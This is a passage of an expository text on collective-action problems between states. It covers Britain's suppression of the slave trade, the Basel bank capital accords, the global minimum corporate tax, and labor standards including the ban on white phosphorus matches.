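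The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied in 1985 that a few large states could fill the dominant power's role together. Suppose two of the states in the example get 25 each from the patrol. Neither would pay 30 alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 15 and gains 10. If either backs out, there is no patrol and it gains nothing, so each does best to pay as long as the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Snidal concluded that the decline of a dominant power could even leave the group better off.

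Funding the patrol is harder with three states of that size. Any two of them could pay for it, so each would prefer that the other two do. Those two can't punish the third by canceling the patrol without hurting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this difficulty for any subgroup that provides a good for everyone.

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, accepted that large actors have more reason than small ones to provide shared goods and to organize others to provide them. But in a book two years later, he argued that cooperation could outlast the dominance of the state that started it. States deal with one another repeatedly, and the rules and organizations a leader leaves behind help them see who is complying.

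Snidal also pointed out that the theory mixes two kinds of leader. A benevolent leader bears the burden itself, while a coercive one makes others contribute, perhaps to a goal that mainly suits the leader. Britain acted as both when it set out to end the Atlantic slave trade.

### Britain against the slave trade

British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, expecting other countries to follow. Most did not, and their merchants took over the business Britain had given up.

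Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, most of them from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23% of their income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05% of national income. More than half of the estimated cost was lost income from the slave trade and lost exports to the British West Indies. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850 as competitors went on importing slaves. The estimates of lost income and exports depend on what British trade would have been without the ban, so they are much less certain than the naval budget. By these estimates, Britain lost far more by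 holding back alone (the S in the payoff table) than it spent on policing others.

To stop foreign slavers, Britain first needed permission to search their ships, because international law protected merchant ships at sea in peacetime. British diplomats negotiated treaties that let each country's navy search the other's merchant ships. They also sought joint courts to try captured crews, and the right to seize ships that were clearly equipped to carry slaves but had none on board yet. Britain paid for some of this cooperation, giving Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty.

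When a treaty allowed the navy to search ships under one flag, slavers switched to another, often that of the United States, which refused searches until 1862. They still transported about 2.1 million enslaved people across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, or about 525,000 in each decade. The navy kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty by the mid-1840s. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, far fewer than slavers transported in those four decades.

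Britain achieved more by coercing the countries that bought slaves. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships. Brazil passed a law against the trade that September and this time enforced it. The number of enslaved people brought to Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to fewer than 1,000 in 1852. Historians disagree about how much of this decline the British attacks caused, since Brazilian leaders had their own reasons to act, including fear of slave revolts.

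Force did not work against strong countries. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused such anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. Britain also backed down when the United States objected to inspections of ships flying the American flag. Even so, Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the slave trade, and French and American decisions with the rest.

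Britain was powerful enough to be the large member of a privileged group, but it did not gain enough from suppressing the slave trade to fit that role. Kaufmann and Pape found no material benefit that came near the cost, although French and American observers suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. Its new bases in West Africa were far from the valuable trade routes. Almost the only people in Britain who would have profited from depriving Cuba and Brazil of slaves were the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence by then.

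Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's action against slavery through religion and elections. Methodists, Baptists and other Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the country. After Britain extended the vote in 1832, they made up about 21% of the electorate. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in a national election, so neither could risk losing these voters. This put the campaign's supporters, though a minority, in a strong position to make a powerful state act.

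Having no partners may have helped to keep Britain going. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that governments that share a burden tend to ask whether they are paying too much, while a government acting alone can treat persistence as a matter of national pride. This is a guess from a single case, but it goes against the common assumption that countries always contribute more when others do.

Britain imposed its aim of ending the slave trade on the states it could overpower and waited for the rest. The other slave-trading states mostly did not want the trade to end, so Britain was not leading them out of a shared trap. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that governments should use force sparingly in such campaigns. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges the campaign largely successful in the end but stresses its far-reaching side effects. In Lagos,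 for example, British intervention against the slave trade ended in annexation in 1861.

### Why bank regulators feared acting alone

The United States had more to gain when it took the lead on bank capital. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. If borrowers default, this money absorbs the losses before depositors and other lenders to the bank lose anything.

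Capital is also expensive. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% and depositors accept 5%. A bank that funds a loan of 100 with 8 of capital and 92 of deposits has to earn 5.8 to satisfy both. A bank with only 4 of capital has to earn 5.4, so it can undercut its rival by almost half a percentage point. (Shareholders should in theory accept a lower return from a safer bank, which would narrow the gap, but bankers rarely expect them to.)

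If one country makes its banks hold more capital, those banks risk losing business to banks from countries that don't. Each regulator therefore has a reason to keep the rules loose, even if all of them would prefer safer banks. Kapstein's *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* calls the result "competitive deregulation".

Swiss banks got their capital rules loosened. By 1960 the big banks together had 16% less capital than the law required. They had been lobbying for easier rules, arguing that share capital was their most expensive source of funds and often comparing themselves with foreign competitors. The regulator did not force them to shrink. In 1961 the government let banks count part of their hidden reserves as capital, and later changes let them count more. The big banks' average capital fell from 7.4% of assets in the 1950s to 5.9% in the 1980s, though part of that decline came from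 fast growth.

In August 1982, Mexico announced it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent more to Latin America than their capital, so a general default could have ruined them. The US government wanted to give the International Monetary Fund more money to lend to the debtors, but many voters and members of Congress saw this as a bailout for reckless banks.

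Congress approved the money in November 1983 but attached the International Lending Supervision Act, which required American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks. The banks complained that higher requirements would handicap them against Japanese banks, which held much less capital and whose share of international lending was growing toward more than a third. According to the Cato Institute, Congress answered this objection by linking higher capital to an international accord. The act directed American officials to press other governments to strengthen their banks too.

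### From two countries to an international standard

The countries that mattered most already had a place to negotiate. Since 1974, regulators from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland. Their discussions of capital moved slowly, partly because the countries measured it in different ways.

The United States and Britain then went ahead without the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* credits the heads of their central banks, Paul Volcker and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, with pushing the agreement through. The talks took three months. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) set out the terms that January. All banks in both countries would have to meet the same minimum capital standard. Regulators would sort assets into five classes of risk and count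 promises to lend as well as actual loans.

The notice said only that Britain and the United States hoped Japan and the rest of the Group of Ten would follow. But New York and London were the two most important centers of international banking, and foreign banks needed permission to open or expand there. If American and British regulators applied their standard when deciding whether to grant it, a bank with too little capital could lose access to both cities.

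This implied threat can change a country's choice without offering it anything. Suppose Japan's banks earn 10 under the old rules, 7 under the new standard, and 4 if they keep the old rules but lose access to New York and London. Japan would reject the standard if it could keep the old rules and still earn 10. Once the United States and Britain have agreed, that option is gone, so Japan accepts 7 rather than 4. A large market gives a government similar leverage in other fields, as the United States has over corporate tax. Control of a vital product, such as advanced AI chips, can also give a government this leverage.

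The Basel regulators had a draft by December 1987 and adopted the final accord in July 1988, with full compliance due by the end of 1992. Each country had to write the accord into its own rules because it was not a treaty. According to the Cato Institute, more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

### The 8% rule

The accord required a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that stands for its risk, then adds up the results:

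| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Bonds of rich-country governments | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **300** | | **150** | **12** |

This bank needs 12 of capital against assets of 300, or 4%. If it sold its company loans and bought government bonds, it would need only 4. The weights were meant to stop banks from swapping safe assets for risky ones while still meeting the rule, which a flat percentage of all assets would encourage. But they were crude, because a loan to a struggling company needed the same 8 of capital as a loan to a very safe one.

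### Stability for all, or a burden for Japan?

Political scientists disagree about what the accord achieved. Kapstein treats it as a solution to the regulators' shared problem, reached under American and British leadership. In his account, each country wanted sounder banks, but acting alone would have put its own banks at a competitive disadvantage. By moving together, the countries avoided that disadvantage and escaped a race to the bottom.

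Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject that account. They argue that American politicians were caught between voters who wanted tougher rules for banks and banks that did not want to lose business to foreigners. An international standard would satisfy both groups by moving some of the cost to foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial power to rule out keeping things as they were. If they are right, Japan was in the position of the country that had to choose between 7 and 4, and it had not been in a trap.

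The accord's stated aims fit both accounts. They were to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks", as the Cato Institute quotes them. The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the agreement came about, because years of discussion in Basel had produced no common minimum before the American and British announcement. But that order doesn't show that stability was a pretext, since a regulator who sincerely fears a banking crisis has just as much reason to threaten a reluctant country.

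The accord was not very successful at first if its aim was to burden Japanese banks. Japan won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealized gains on shares as capital, and Japanese share prices were soaring. The economist John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% over the events leading up to the accord, which suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the banks. The concession became a weakness after share prices collapsed in 1990, because the banks' capital shrank just as their borrowers got into trouble. Japan's regulators later let the banks fill the gap in their capital with items of doubtful value, such as tax savings that depended on future profits. Although American pressure could get Japan to adopt the rule, Japanese officials still decided how strictly to apply it.

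### Capital rose and risk moved

The average capital of large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a working group of the Basel regulators. The rise reversed a long decline in several countries and included banks whose governments had been reluctant. The accord was one of several causes. The United States also passed a tougher banking law of its own in 1991, and investors who had watched banks fail wanted more capital.

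Banks also looked for lightly regulated activities. The Anglo-American proposal of 1987 would have counted lending commitments reviewed every year at 10% of their value, but the final accord counted commitments of up to one year at zero. Banks therefore wrote 364-day credit lines and used some of them to support separate companies that held mortgage securities off the banks' books.

Banks could also lower their capital requirements by repackaging loans. A bank that kept $100 of mortgages needed $4 of capital. If it turned them into securities and sold them, it needed none. From 2002, an American bank that bought $100 of such securities with a top credit rating needed only $1.60, even though the houses and borrowers were the same. A second accord, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate many of the risk weights. This made the weights more precise in principle, but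 also gave each bank a way to lower its own requirement.

In 2008, many securities with top ratings turned out to be far riskier than their weights implied. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, reported core capital of about 11% of its risk-weighted assets days before it collapsed in September. Governments in several countries had to rescue banks that met the international standard on paper. The zero weight proved too low a few years later, when private investors, including many European banks, lost more than half the value of their Greek government bonds.

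The accord shows that rivals who can no longer compete on a measured quantity may compete on how they measure it, much as boat owners build bigger boats when the number of boats is limited. It was a partial escape from the collective-action trap because it controlled banks' capital ratios better than their risk-taking. Banks would not necessarily have been safer without it, since they might have held even less capital.

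### Waiting for the United States

The regulators responded with Basel III, which came in two main parts. In 2010 they raised the minimum for core capital, the highest-quality kind, added extra buffers and introduced a backstop limit that does not depend on risk weights. Large international banks' core capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% by the early 2020s.

The final part, agreed in December 2017, restricts banks' own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's only assets are company loans that need 8 of capital under the standard weights, and its own model gives 4, the bank must hold 5.8.

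Nine years later, the United States has still not put this part into effect. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised large banks' requirements by 16%, and a 2024 revision cut the increase to 9% for the very largest (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Banks fought both. In March 2026 the regulators dropped the 2023 plan and published new proposals (R Street Institute, 2026, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*), which set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

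Other governments have adjusted to the delay. The European Union has applied most of the final rules since January 2025. But it postponed the rules on trading, where its banks compete most directly with American ones, first to 2026 and then to January 2027. Britain announced in January 2025 that it would wait until January 2027 to start, citing uncertainty about American plans.

In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie asks whether an American retreat would end the idea of a level playing field in bank capital. So far other jurisdictions have postponed rules without abandoning them, which fits Keohane's view that cooperation can continue after its leader loses enthusiasm. But if the Federal Reserve settles on weaker rules, European banks will be able to make the same argument about the United States that American banks made about Japan in 1983.

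## The global minimum corporate tax

A country that taxes company profits lightly can attract business from countries that tax them more. Corporate tax rates around the world averaged 40.2% in 1980 and 23.6% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Governments generally cut tax breaks to make up for the lower rates, so revenue did not fall in proportion.

Suppose two countries each have 50 units of profit that will stay whatever the tax. Companies will move another 100 to the country with the lower rate, or split it evenly if the rates are equal. If both countries charge 30%, each collects 30. If one cuts its rate to 25%, it collects 37.5 and the other only 15. If both cut, each collects 25, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A tiny country with almost no profits of its own is not in this dilemma, because it can charge 5%, attract the 100 and collect 5, far more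 than it could get from its own companies. It gains from tax competition and has no reason to want it to end.

Companies often move profits without moving any work. For example, a group can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have its other subsidiaries pay it royalties. Wier and Zucman (2022), in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019*, found that multinationals booked about 37% of their profits in havens throughout 2015–2019, even though governments were carrying out an earlier plan against tax avoidance. Wier and Zucman (2023) later reported that the amount shifted grew from $616 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

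### Who collects the missing tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ran the negotiations. A group works out its tax rate separately for each country where it operates, as the OECD's *Pillar Two Model Rules in a nutshell* explains. If the rate in one country is below 15%, other governments can claim the difference unless that country does. The order is:

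1. The country where the group earned the profit may collect a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect the money under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to where the group has its employees and tangible assets.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, and €20 million of that profit is exempt from the top-up because the group has staff and assets there. The top-up is 10% of the other €80 million, or €8 million, which covers the gap between 5% and the 15% minimum. The group pays €13 million in total, whoever collects the top-up. If the low-tax country collects it, its revenue rises from €5 million to €13 million. Otherwise another government collects the €8 million, and the low-tax country gives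 up that revenue without becoming more attractive to the group.

The parent company's country is in a similar position. Without the undertaxed profits rule, it could attract headquarters by refusing to collect top-ups. The rule lets other countries collect the money instead, so two countries with three quarters and one quarter of the group's remaining staff and assets could collect €6 million and €2 million respectively.

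This lets the tax spread without everyone's consent. Countries that joined the agreement did not have to adopt the rules, according to wording reproduced by RegFollower, a tax news service. But once enough large markets apply them, a country that refuses loses revenue without helping its companies. Bank regulators had similar leverage over foreign banks that wanted access to New York and London, but using it would have meant turning business away. Tax authorities earn money by penalizing outsiders, so they avoid Olson's problem of who will pay for enforcement.

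The penalty reaches only corporate groups that operate in a country applying the rules, and a country outside the agreement may be strong enough to retaliate.

### Adoption and revenue

The European Union moved first among the large economies, although its tax laws need every member's consent. Hungary, whose 9% rate is the lowest in the EU, blocked the directive for months and gave way in December 2022 as part of a bargain over EU funds. Most members had to apply the income inclusion rule from the end of 2023 and the undertaxed profits rule a year later. By July 2026, more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the minimum tax, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. China and India had taken no substantial steps toward it.

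Many low-tax countries responded as the example predicts. The Tax Foundation counted 33 countries and territories with no corporate tax or a rate below 15%, and 15 of them had a domestic top-up by 2025. Bermuda had promised companies an exemption from any new income tax until 2035, but in December 2023 it introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals. Ireland kept its ordinary 12.5% rate and tops up the tax on large groups to 15%. Ireland expects this to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands still have no top-up, even though other governments could take the money instead.

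The tax has raised less than the OECD projected. The first two figures in the table come from Business Standard, the third from the OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024) and the last from Reuters.

| Date of OECD estimate | Extra revenue per year |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $150 billion |
| January 2023 | $220 billion |
| January 2024 | $155–192 billion |
| July 2026, for 2024 only | $90–124 billion |

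Even the last figure is an estimate, not a count of receipts. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, the OECD paper behind it, compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Tax rates rose more for those above it, and the paper used this difference to estimate revenue. The largest multinationals are far above the threshold and may have responded differently.

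The tax was also only partly in force in its first year, because the undertaxed profits rule and the top-up taxes in ten of the low-tax countries did not start until 2025. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, attributes more of the shortfall to the forecasts, which assumed that nearly every country would adopt the tax.

Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, also argues that countries could have achieved much the same without an agreement. Tax rates rose most for groups whose own country applied the income inclusion rule, and any country can tax its own companies' foreign profits. The United States has done so since 2018, initially at roughly 10%. This is a fair objection to the idea that no country dares to act alone. But a country that acts alone puts its companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones, which may be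 why the American rate was so low and few other countries followed.

### The American threat

President Joe Biden's administration supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never put it into law. Other countries could still use the undertaxed profits rule to tax American companies on profits earned anywhere, including at home. On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States without an act of Congress. His memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (Federal Register, 2025), also ordered officials to prepare protective measures.

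In May the House of Representatives passed a retaliatory tax, Section 899, on people and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered discriminatory, including any that applied the undertaxed profits rule. Their tax rate on certain American income would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026). Congress's tax estimators expected the tax to raise $116 billion over ten years but to lose money toward the end of that period. Foreigners would probably have invested less, so carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States too.

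The United States never had to carry out the threat. On June 27, 2025, the Treasury secretary asked Congress to drop Section 899, and the next day the G7 (2025) announced an understanding that other countries would stop applying the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule to groups with an American parent. The G7 statement called the removal of Section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". The 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax negotiations adopted the arrangement on January 5, 2026. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes where they operate, but they are exempt from the other two rules for financial years starting in 2026 or later (EY, 2026).

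American groups remain subject to the American minimum tax, which Congress raised to at least 12.6% starting in 2026. That tax lets a group average its foreign taxes across countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in Germany, where it pays $30 million in tax, and $100 million in a haven that charges nothing. Its average rate is 15%, so it owes the United States nothing more. The OECD's rules apply to each country separately and would require a top-up of $15 million for the haven, before any exemption for staff and assets. Under the 2026 arrangement, only the haven can collect that money.

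### Did the agreement survive?

Supporters say compromise saved the agreement. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) presents the arrangement as a way to preserve what the tax had achieved. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, pointed out that American companies in the EU still pay the domestic top-up tax. Bloomberg Government's *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the exemption limits what future Congresses can do, because it depends on American tax rates staying high enough.

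On the other reading, the largest member left. The US Treasury called the outcome "a historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty" in *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*. Olivo's *EU Panel Seeks Fixes For 'Imbalances' From Pillar 2 Carveout* (2026) reports a European Parliament committee's complaint that the exemption puts European companies at a disadvantage. A 2025 brief from the German research institute ZEW had already urged the EU to suspend the tax on the grounds that no other large economy applied it, although Japan and Britain did.

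The exemption covers the companies that had shifted the most profit. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated that American multinationals shift twice as much profit as others, relative to their size abroad. Michel argues that the exemption nevertheless cost little, because the OECD's estimate of the rise in tax rates is larger when it leaves out American groups. But a temporary exemption may have protected those groups in 2024, so the estimate is weak evidence of what they would have paid later.

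The United States had never adopted the tax, but it freed its companies from the penalty for staying outside. This also changes the choice facing low-tax countries. In the earlier example, if the group is American and the low-tax country drops its top-up, no other foreign government can collect the €8 million. The country can again attract American groups by taxing them less. Dropping the top-up would still lose it revenue from other groups, because their home countries would collect the top-up instead.

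Governments have kept adopting the tax so far. The Philippines was preparing a domestic top-up tax in June 2026 (Magsaysay, 2026, *BIR prepares for global minimum tax*), and Saudi Arabia will introduce one in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). This is some evidence that the agreement survived, although a government short of money might have wanted the tax anyway. A review due by 2029 will examine how many countries have domestic top-up taxes and whether companies are restructuring to shift profits.

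### What is left of the race

Corporate tax rates have stopped falling. The average across the countries in the negotiations dropped from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and was still 21.2% in 2025, according to the OECD. The minimum tax cannot fully explain this, because the decline had slowed before countries agreed to it.

It is too early to say how much profit shifting has fallen. Using a model, the OECD (2026) predicts that the tax will reduce it by 23% to 45% compared with having no such tax, even with the American exemption, but notes that the effects may take time. In the first year's data, tax rates were higher and there was no significant loss of jobs or investment, but companies can take years to change their investment plans. FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax transparency, found that American companies' disclosures for 2025 still showed widespread use of havens.

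Governments can also give back with subsidies what they collect in tax. The rules treat a refundable tax credit, which the government pays in cash if it exceeds the tax due, as income to the company. Suppose a company earns 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a refundable credit of 10. Its income counts as 110, so the minimum tax is 16.5 and the top-up is 1.5. The company keeps 8.5 of the 10. With an ordinary credit, its tax would count as only 5, and a top-up of 10 would cancel the whole benefit. (Both figures ignore the exemption for staff and assets.)

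The 2026 package also loosened the rules for ordinary credits, so countries can now offer some tax breaks tied to local staff or assets without triggering a top-up. The United States has its own tax break for exports, which Congress expanded in 2025. That tax break saved Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $4 billion each that year, according to FACT Coalition.

The exemption for local activity also lets countries compete for factories. It started at 8% of the value of tangible assets plus 10% of payroll, and both percentages will fall to 5% by 2033. A group with €150 million in assets and an €80 million payroll could exempt €20 million at the original rates but only €11.5 million at the final ones. This would raise the top-up in the example from €8 million to €8.85 million. The exemption gives almost nothing to a haven with a mailbox and no workers, so it pushes countries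 to compete for real investment.

Poorer countries may be the worst placed in this new competition. Many cannot afford refundable credits, and companies may press them for ordinary tax breaks now that the rules allow more of them, according to *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?*, an article by the Brussels think tank Bruegel in World Commerce Review. The minimum tax was partly meant to give these countries a reason to refuse such requests.

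## Labor standards and competition on low wages

Governments that compete for factories can offer cheap, unorganized labor as well as low taxes. A country that protects unions may get its workers better pay but lose the factory to a neighbor that doesn't. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck worried about this in 1890, when he invited other European governments to a conference on labor law. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) quotes his argument that no country could create such protections alone without hurting its ability to compete.

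In a race to the bottom, governments weaken labor protections because their rivals have done so or because they expect rivals to. Low wages alone do not amount to such a race. Workers in poor countries earn less mainly because they produce less per hour, and they may gain from exports that compete on low wages.

### Do countries lower their standards together?

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labor standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, plausibly because a government can stop sending inspectors quietly, whereas repealing a law attracts attention. It was strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

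An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), covered 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. Davies and Vadlamannati used an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as forming unions, bargaining and striking. For each country, they averaged the scores of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. When that average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by about 0.4 points. Among countries with weak standards, a fall of one standard deviation elsewhere lowered the enforcement score by 4.3%, compared with 0.8% among those with stronger standards.

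Scores might also fall together for other reasons, such as a worldwide recession. The researchers controlled for a steady trend over time but not for shocks particular to each year. When they added controls for those shocks, the link turned strongly negative. They regard this as an artifact. Each country's own score is left out of the average it is compared with, so a country with a high score always faces a slightly lower average than a country with a low score does. The explanation is plausible, but the finding still depends on a choice of method.

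Im and McLaren (2023), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, tested whether labor rights weaken when foreign investment becomes easier to get, and found little evidence that globalization strengthens or weakens them. A country's politics can affect both its investment and its labor rights, so Im and McLaren (2021), in a draft of the paper, predicted each country's investment from what its usual investors were doing elsewhere. If Japanese companies had supplied most of a country's early investment and then expanded around the world, that country could expect more investment for reasons unrelated to its labor laws. On average, the extra investment had no significant effect on labor rights. In countries whose rivals were nearby, rights tended to rise with investment, the opposite of what one would expect if countries were weakening labor rights to compete for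 it.

Both findings could be right, since governments might follow one another's standards without foreign investment driving them down. In Im and McLaren's theoretical model, cheaper production abroad does not weaken workers' bargaining rights, but adding more rival host countries eventually reduces those rights to nothing.

Trade can also push standards up. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to places with strong labor laws tended to adopt stronger laws themselves. When the labor-law score of a country's export destinations was one point higher, the country's own score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. The link with actual labor practices was less than half as strong. *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?* (Mosley and Uno, 2007) found that foreign investment was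 associated with better labor rights and trade competition with worse ones.

These studies all draw on the same index, so they are less independent than they seem. The index leaves out wages, hours and workplace safety, and it relies on reported violations, so a country where abuses are easier to report can look worse. The evidence that countries with weak standards compete through lax enforcement is better than the evidence for a general race to the bottom.

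### The ban on white phosphorus matches

In the 19th century, manufacturers used white phosphorus to make matches that would strike on any surface. Workers dipped wooden splints into a heated mixture and breathed the fumes. Some developed "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) says the victims were often young women, who suffered severe pain and lost parts of their jaws. Howard Fischer reports that symptoms in Zürich began about five years after people started the work. He also reports death rates as high as 40%.

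Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, but larger countries hesitated. By the end of the century, manufacturers could make strike-anywhere matches with a safe substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide. At a conference in 1905, most of the powers present supported a ban on condition that all of them, and Japan, accepted it. This condition, which the British member of Parliament Charles Dilke described in a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1905), would have let Japan block the ban by staying out.

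The convention that seven countries signed in Bern in September 1906 dropped that condition. Its text, reproduced in the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), commits each member to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The convention created no inspectorate and set no penalties. Members enforced the ban at home and sent one another their laws and reports.

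The import ban probably mattered most. It protected manufacturers in member countries from cheaper poisonous matches in their home market, so governments had less reason to wait for Japan. Manufacturers still risked losing sales in countries outside the agreement, but that risk shrank as more countries joined.

Britain declined to sign the convention banning white phosphorus in matches in 1906 (Hansard, 1906) but joined two years later. India joined in 1919, Japan in 1921 and China in 1923 (Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*). They were among 13 countries that joined after the new International Labour Organization (ILO) recommended it in 1919, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924).

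The United States stayed out of the convention, and its states faced the same trap as European countries. Moss explains that nearly everyone involved supported a ban, but no state wanted to go first and drive its match factories away. Congress had no power to regulate manufacturing within a state.

Medical experts had assured reformers that American match factories were too clean for the disease to occur. John Andrews, of the American Association for Labor Legislation, then investigated 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found more than 150 cases, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). In these factories, 95% of the women and 83% of the children worked in contact with phosphorus, compared with 44% of the men.

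The Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on the substitute. It began to support legislation only after Andrews's association documented cases among Diamond's workers, which the company had denied. A ban could have left smaller manufacturers dependent on Diamond, so the company offered them licenses. In January 1911, it gave up the patent at President William Taft's request. This made it much harder to argue that the ban was a way for Diamond to shut out its rivals.

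Congress lacked power over manufacturing, so it used its power to tax. *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the tax at two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches cost about five cents, so the tax added 10 to 20 cents and made white phosphorus matches impossible to sell. The law also banned their import starting in 1913 and their export starting in 1914, and required foreign governments to certify that matches sent to the United States were safe. Chemists soon developed a quick way to tell white phosphorus from the safe forms, according to *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996).

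This was close to a full escape. The substitute kept the cost low but could not have ended the race alone, because Diamond had still exposed its workers to white phosphorus while it owned the patent. Compliance with the ban was also easy to check. Greenhill and colleagues distinguish product standards, which concern what is in a good, from process standards, which concern how it is made. A customs officer can test a match for phosphorus but cannot tell from a shirt whether the person who sewed it was free to join a union. World trade rules also generally prevent countries from blocking imports because of how they were made, with an exception for prison labor.

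### A floor under competition between American states

Congress also tried to end child labor by taxing it, but the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1922. American states therefore kept competing on labor costs. Cotton mill owners in New England complained that they were losing business to mills in the South, where wages were lower and labor laws were weaker.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required overtime pay after 44 hours a week, and restricted child labor. It also barred companies from shipping goods made in violation of these rules across state lines. A state could no longer attract a factory by allowing wages below the minimum, because the factory could not legally ship its goods to other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1941.

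The law initially covered only about a fifth of American workers and left out farm and domestic workers, who included many Black workers in the South. States could still compete on wages above the minimum and by making unions harder to form. But inspectors and courts could enforce the minimum in every state, including those whose politicians had opposed it.

Congress had already used a different method to get every state to adopt unemployment insurance. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, employers owed a federal tax of 3% of their payroll, but could offset 90% of it with contributions to an approved state plan. An employer with a payroll of $100,000 owed the federal government $3,000 in a state without a plan, but only $300 in a state with one if it paid $2,700 into the plan. A state without a plan would therefore save its employers nothing and would give up the $2,700. Moss notes that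 every state had a satisfactory plan within two years. The global minimum tax puts similar pressure on low-tax countries.

### Why the ILO achieved less

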